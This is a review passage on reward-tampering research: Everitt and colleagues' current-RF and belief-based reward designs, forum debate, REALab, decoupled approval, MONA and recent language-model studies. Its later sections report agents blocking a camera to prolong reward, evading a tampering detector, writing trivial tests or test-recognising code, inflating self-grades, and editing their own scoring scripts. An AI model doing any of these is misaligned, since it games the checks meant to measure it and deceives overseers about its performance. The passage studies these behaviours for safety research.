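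These advantages depend on the likelihood function, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback for every intended reward and state of the world. The agent can't learn this function from its data, because it never observes the intended reward. The designers therefore have to supply it, which in effect means describing in advance what tampered feedback looks like. If they rate the fool as highly as the expert, the agent may ask both and average their answers. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent ignore future changes to the likelihood function, so that it at least has no reason to stop the designers from correcting the function.

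The counterfactual design places weaker requirements on the likelihood function. The designers choose a fixed safe policy, perhaps one trained in an isolated simulation to less than human competence. The agent predicts what reward function the user's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed that policy, then uses that function to score the states it expects to bring about. In one gridworld, the safe policy keeps the agent in the half of the board where the expert is. Asking the fool has no effect on the score, because the agent would never have met the fool under the safe policy.

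Nobody has tampered with the feedback in the hypothetical case, so the agent can take it at face value and learn from it with an ordinary procedure. But predicting that feedback is difficult, because the agent needs an accurate causal model of what its user would have said in a history that never happened. Everitt and colleagues expect this to be about as computationally demanding as full Bayesian learning. The safe policy must also produce enough useful feedback. A policy under which the agent never met the expert would be safe, but the agent would learn little about what the user wants.

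### Rewards that are harder to deceive

All of these designs can still fail if the reward function receives false information. The natural counterpart of current-RF optimisation would be to score the future with the present sensors, but this is much harder to arrange because the relationship between the world and what a camera shows is complex and largely outside the designers' control, whereas the reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer.

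History-based rewards give the reward function the agent's whole record of observations and actions instead of only the latest observation. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the function could then account for the agent having stepped on the tile that creates them. But the observations still feed into the reward, so tampering remains worthwhile unless the function detects it. The designers have to write or train a function that scores entire histories correctly, including ones with tricks they haven't thought of.

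Belief-based rewards depend on what the agent believes about the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues take the idea from a 2012 paper by Bill Hibbard. An agent that covers its camera with pictures of diamonds knows that they are pictures, so it doesn't believe there are more diamonds in the goal area. Its only incentive regarding the camera is to keep it informative.

This doesn't encourage the agent to deceive itself, provided that it plans with its present beliefs about future states rather than those it expects to have later. An agent that considers altering its own memory can predict that it will then believe there are more diamonds, but it also predicts that the number of diamonds won't have increased. This argument applies to the agent as a whole, but its planning process may still find plans that score well only because the world model is wrong. Everitt and colleagues consider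 this less dangerous than the other problems, since it usually makes the agent ineffective.

The main weakness of belief-based rewards is that designers have to find the relevant beliefs inside the agent. Its internal representation may be unintelligible and may change as it learns. The representation probably mixes beliefs about the world with beliefs about the camera, so designers who attach the reward to the wrong part could still reward fake diamonds.

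### Combining the designs

The designs are compatible because they specify different things: which reward function scores the future, what information that function receives, and how the agent predicts its own later actions. An agent could, for instance, apply its current reward function to its present beliefs about future states while ignoring later changes to the function. Everitt and colleagues also suggest running several agents side by side, each learning the reward in a different way, and letting them vote on or veto one another's plans.

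Even a combined design needs a good reward function, and specifying one remains an unsolved problem. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a lift rewarded for keeping waiting times short. Its best policy is to pick passengers up quickly and never let them out. If the designers also penalise travel time, the lift may neglect the upper floors at busy times, even with its reward function intact and accurate information about who is waiting.

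## Reception on the Alignment Forum and tests in learning agents

The August 2019 preprint on reward tampering drew comments on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue their designers' intended goals. Commenters largely accepted the case for current-RF optimisation but questioned whether the idea was new, whether it needs a clear boundary between the reward function and the rest of the world, and how much of the problem it solves.

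### Novelty

One commenter thought the paper spent many pages on the fairly simple idea that an agent has no reason to change its current goals if it uses them to judge its plans. Users of LessWrong, a related discussion site, had debated versions of this idea for at least a decade. The commenter also found it odd that the preprint presented the result as perhaps surprising. One of the paper's authors replied that they hadn't expected it to surprise LessWrong users, but that it tended to surprise reinforcement learning researchers. Another commenter thought people kept solving the same problems again and worried that this was a sign of an unhealthy field.

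Everitt agreed that solutions to reward function tampering had long existed, but said they were scattered across papers that used different formalisms. He and his co-authors had written the paper for reinforcement learning researchers who didn't know the safety literature, and it was partly a review of that literature. They also wanted to know whether reinforcement learning could be made safe or whether advanced AI would need a different framework. One of the insights he considered most useful was that every tampering problem corresponds to an unwanted path in a causal influence diagram, and that essentially all the solutions remove such a path.

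This reply largely concedes the point about current-RF optimisation, which the paper traces to earlier work. The paper has a stronger claim to originality in classifying problems and solutions by their paths.

Another commenter thought that diagrams with several time steps made the subject needlessly complicated, because games with one or two steps capture most of the interesting cases. The tampering diagram already has only two decisions, the minimum needed to show time-inconsistency. The same commenter objected that a sum of rewards can't naturally express many preferences, such as preferences between possible worlds. Current-RF optimisation doesn't address this objection, because it keeps the sum and changes only the function that supplies the rewards.

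### The boundary between the reward function and the world

Issue 71 of the Alignment Newsletter covered the Medium post. Flo, who summarised it, doubted that current-RF optimisation was feasible, because the agent seemed to need detailed knowledge of the rewards it would get in hypothetical situations. The method also seemed to need a sharp distinction between changing the reward and changing the world in a way that affects the reward, which Flo expected to be very fuzzy in real problems.

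Rohin Shah agreed and pointed to the post's example of a gridworld based on the game Baba Is You. Everitt and colleagues had called it tampering when the agent pushed the reward word so that rocks counted toward its reward. Shah knew the original game and would have called this a perfectly legitimate way to play, since players are supposed to change the rules.

A forum commenter similarly objected that the model neatly labels the actions that affect the agent's goals, when in reality these would be a messy subset of all the actions that affect the world. Everitt replied that the labels are a tool for researchers. The agent's actions simply change its environment, and current-RF optimisation needs only query access to the reward function.

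Everitt's reply answers part of the newsletter's objection. A current-RF agent doesn't have to decide whether an action counts as tampering, but its designers still draw that boundary when they choose which function it can query. In the Baba Is You layout, they could give it the rule that the words currently spell out, which rewards diamonds, and the agent would then gain nothing by pushing the word. They could instead give it the complete rules of the game, under which the reward also depends on where the words are. The word's position is then part of the state, so pushing the word and then collecting rocks scores well.

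Flo's doubt about hypothetical rewards also applies when people supply the reward, because designers have to train a model of a person's judgement before an agent can query it. Shah's example is less of a problem for the 2021 version of the paper, which defines tampering by what the designers assumed. Under that definition, pushing the word isn't tampering if the designers meant the agent to change the rules.

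### Easy and hard wireheading

Another commenter recognised current-RF optimisation as the solution to what the AI researcher Abram Demski, in his post *Stable Pointers to Value II*, had called the easy problem of wireheading. Everitt agreed. He equated Demski's easy problem with reward function tampering, his hard problem with feedback tampering, and his "observation-utility agent" with a current-RF agent. He couldn't fit RF-input tampering into Demski's distinction.

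The 2021 paper classifies feedback tampering as a form of RF tampering, so in its terms the easy problem is only direct RF tampering. Current-RF optimisation does not solve the hard problem because it takes the present reward function as given.

Stuart Armstrong, who studied the same problem with different mathematics, compared the two approaches in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. The agent in his formalism learns about its reward function from its whole history, whereas Everitt and Hutter separate data about the reward function from the states it scores. Armstrong found that the two causal graphs correspond most closely when learning is uninfluenceable.

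### A test environment for tampering

Everitt had described the paper as a stepping stone towards experiments. But in standard simulators, an agent can't tamper with its reward, because the reward reaches it through a channel outside the simulated world. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presented a DeepMind platform without that channel.

They model the problem as a Corrupt Feedback MDP. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with an intended reward function, which the researchers use only to evaluate the agent. The agent learns from feedback instead. At each step it takes an action A_t and submits a query K_t, for example about how good some action would be. The supervisor's true answer is δ(S_t, K_t), but the agent observes

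c(S_{t+1}, K_t, δ(S_t, K_t)),

where c is a corruption function. Because c depends on the next state, an action that changes the world can also change the answer the agent sees.

In REALab, this corruption happens through simulated physics. The agent moves around a 3D world and collects apples. The environment stores each item of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block corrupts the feedback for a single step, and moving the other corrupts it permanently.

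Kumar and colleagues measure tampering as the difference between the value the supervisor wrote and the value the agent read. They acknowledge having no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks undisturbed, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a new training method. The supervisor gives approval, a rating of how good an action is once its long-term consequences are taken into account. At each step:

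1. The agent's policy picks an action to take.
2. The same policy independently picks a second action to ask about.
3. The agent takes the first action, and the supervisor rates the second.
4. The agent reads the rating, which the first action may have corrupted.
5. The learning algorithm uses the rating to adjust how likely the agent is to choose the second action.

In an invented example, the supervisor rates gathering an apple at 1 and moving a block at 0. Moving the block also adds 10 to any rating the agent reads. If the agent always asks about the action it takes, it sees 1 for gathering and 10 for moving the block, so it learns to tamper.

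If the two choices are independent and the agent moves the block half the time, a question about gathering returns 1 or 11, which averages 6, and a question about moving the block returns 0 or 10, which averages 5. The corruption raises both averages equally, so the average for gathering is still higher by 1, the true difference.

The general argument assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating whatever the agent asked about. The observed rating is then δ(s, k) + c_s′, where k is the action in the question and c_s′ is the corruption in the next state. In the version of the method based on policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly, the expected update is

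E[(δ(s, k) + c_s′) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The term ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make k more likely. The corruption separates into its own factor because the action that caused it was chosen independently of k. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must sum to 1. On average, the agent therefore learns what it would have learned from uncorrupted ratings.

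### Results in REALab

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large one is worth 10. The large apple is behind a door, which the agent unlocks by standing on a sensor, and collecting it ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the observed and true feedback ever differed by more than 10. The main results were:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean intended reward |
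|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, trained with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its tampering rate of 6 per cent is a rough measure of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. The Q-learning version needs a correction because the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without the correction, its tampering rate rose from 12 to 19 per cent.

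Ordinary approval already reduced tampering greatly. All the approval agents are short-sighted, meaning they maximise only the rating for the current step, so they have no reason to seek out blocks. The ordinary approval agent mostly gathered apples, but it picked up blocks that were close to its route. Decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering. The standard agent also received a different kind of feedback, so comparing it with the ordinary approval agent doesn't show how much of the initial reduction in tampering came from short-sightedness alone.

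The tampering detector, a neural network, stopped 98 per cent of episodes when tested on a standard agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent that trained with the detector learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and it tampered without being stopped in 46 per cent of episodes.

These results depend on a supervisor who knows the environment unusually well, because a short-sighted agent does well only if the ratings already account for the later effects of its actions. Uesato and colleagues got their ratings from a neural network that had learned the task with secure rewards. They therefore showed that an agent could learn from good ratings without tampering, but not that people could provide such ratings.

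The assumption about corruption is also restrictive. If an assistant persuades its user that addictive games are good, the user's ratings rise only for games. The corruption then depends on the question, and the proof no longer applies. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of the two papers on LessWrong, one commenter welcomed the approach but was nervous about relying on "a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is". The corruption assumption is a model of this kind. Designers have to make some such assumption, because an agent can't learn from feedback that could be corrupted in any way at all.

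### Testing current-RF optimisation itself

Uesato and colleagues saw decoupling as a key idea in current-RF optimisation too, since both methods prevent an action from influencing the feedback used to evaluate it. But their experiments don't test current-RF optimisation, because their agents learned from one rating at a time, while a current-RF agent plans ahead using a reward function it can query.

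*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* includes a version of the rocks and diamonds gridworld among its test environments. A switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while the intended reward still favours diamonds. An ordinary learner exploited the switch, but an agent that screened its own learning updates performed about as well as one trained on the intended reward.

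The screening agent had first trained on a board without the switch, so it began with a sound estimate of what was valuable. The experiment therefore doesn't cover the harder case in the 2021 gridworld, where the reward function is wrong from the start.

### Tampering by language models

Google DeepMind's 2025 method MONA continues the work on short-sighted agents. Farquhar, Shah and colleagues cite both 2021 papers and decoupled approval, and thank Everitt for conversations about applying the diagrams. In MONA, an overseer approves the agent's actions and must judge how useful each one will be later without seeing what it leads to.

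The sensor-tampering test is a gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, which earns 1 point, and the episode ends when the camera detects the box going in. The agent can instead block the camera with a box, which keeps the episode going and lets it push both boxes in. Agents that optimised over enough future steps learned to do this. The MONA agent, which optimised one step at a time, pushed in a single box as intended. It learned from a nearly ideal overseer, whose ratings came from a policy that already solved the task without blocking the camera.

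In another experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. In one example, the tests repeatedly checked that an empty list gave an empty list, and the code just returned an empty list. The model trained with MONA earned less observed reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

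MONA prevents only exploits that take more than one step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their agent sometimes used a single-step exploit, writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Multi-step exploits also returned when the overseer based its approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the task.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models a more direct way to tamper. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was also the reward, Llama's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from an external measure, accuracy was about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even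 when the grades didn't affect the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they set it. The models didn't have to discover how to tamper, because they were asked for the number that became their reward.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how often agents alter their own scoring code. The agents had to improve a machine learning model, and they could edit the script that scored the result. They tried to change the script in about half of the episodes, though nobody had told them to. When the researchers computed the score with a protected copy of the script, no attempt succeeded, but the median running time rose by 25 to 31 per cent.

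The figure of one half needs some caution because it may reflect the agent set-ups more than the models' tendencies. It was the same for both language models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model, and half of each model's episodes came from each of two set-ups. Both models were also far less capable than frontier models. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers reward hacking more broadly, exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

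A language model can also distort its reward function without trying to raise its reward. Many developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers that the language model wrote. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to answer prompts containing "can you" in two ways. About half of its answers were good and mentioned AI, and the rest were poor and didn't mention it. Another language model, GPT-4.1, then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

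In 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12 per cent only the rejected one did. A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour mentions of AI as well as quality. After further training on the preferences, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19 to 100 per cent. A survey of human raters found a similar imbalance in the pairs. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer equally good, the effect disappeared. They leave open whether the effect arises in ordinary training, where nobody has built in the link between quality and bias.

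In a causal diagram, this influence follows the same route as feedback tampering, from the model's outputs through the feedback to the reward function. Hahm and colleagues distinguish it from reward tampering because it reinforces an unwanted behaviour rather than maximising reward. Like the other language-model experiments, theirs did not use current-RF optimisation. That method would probably not have helped, because the model's existing habits had biased the reward model before it was used in training.
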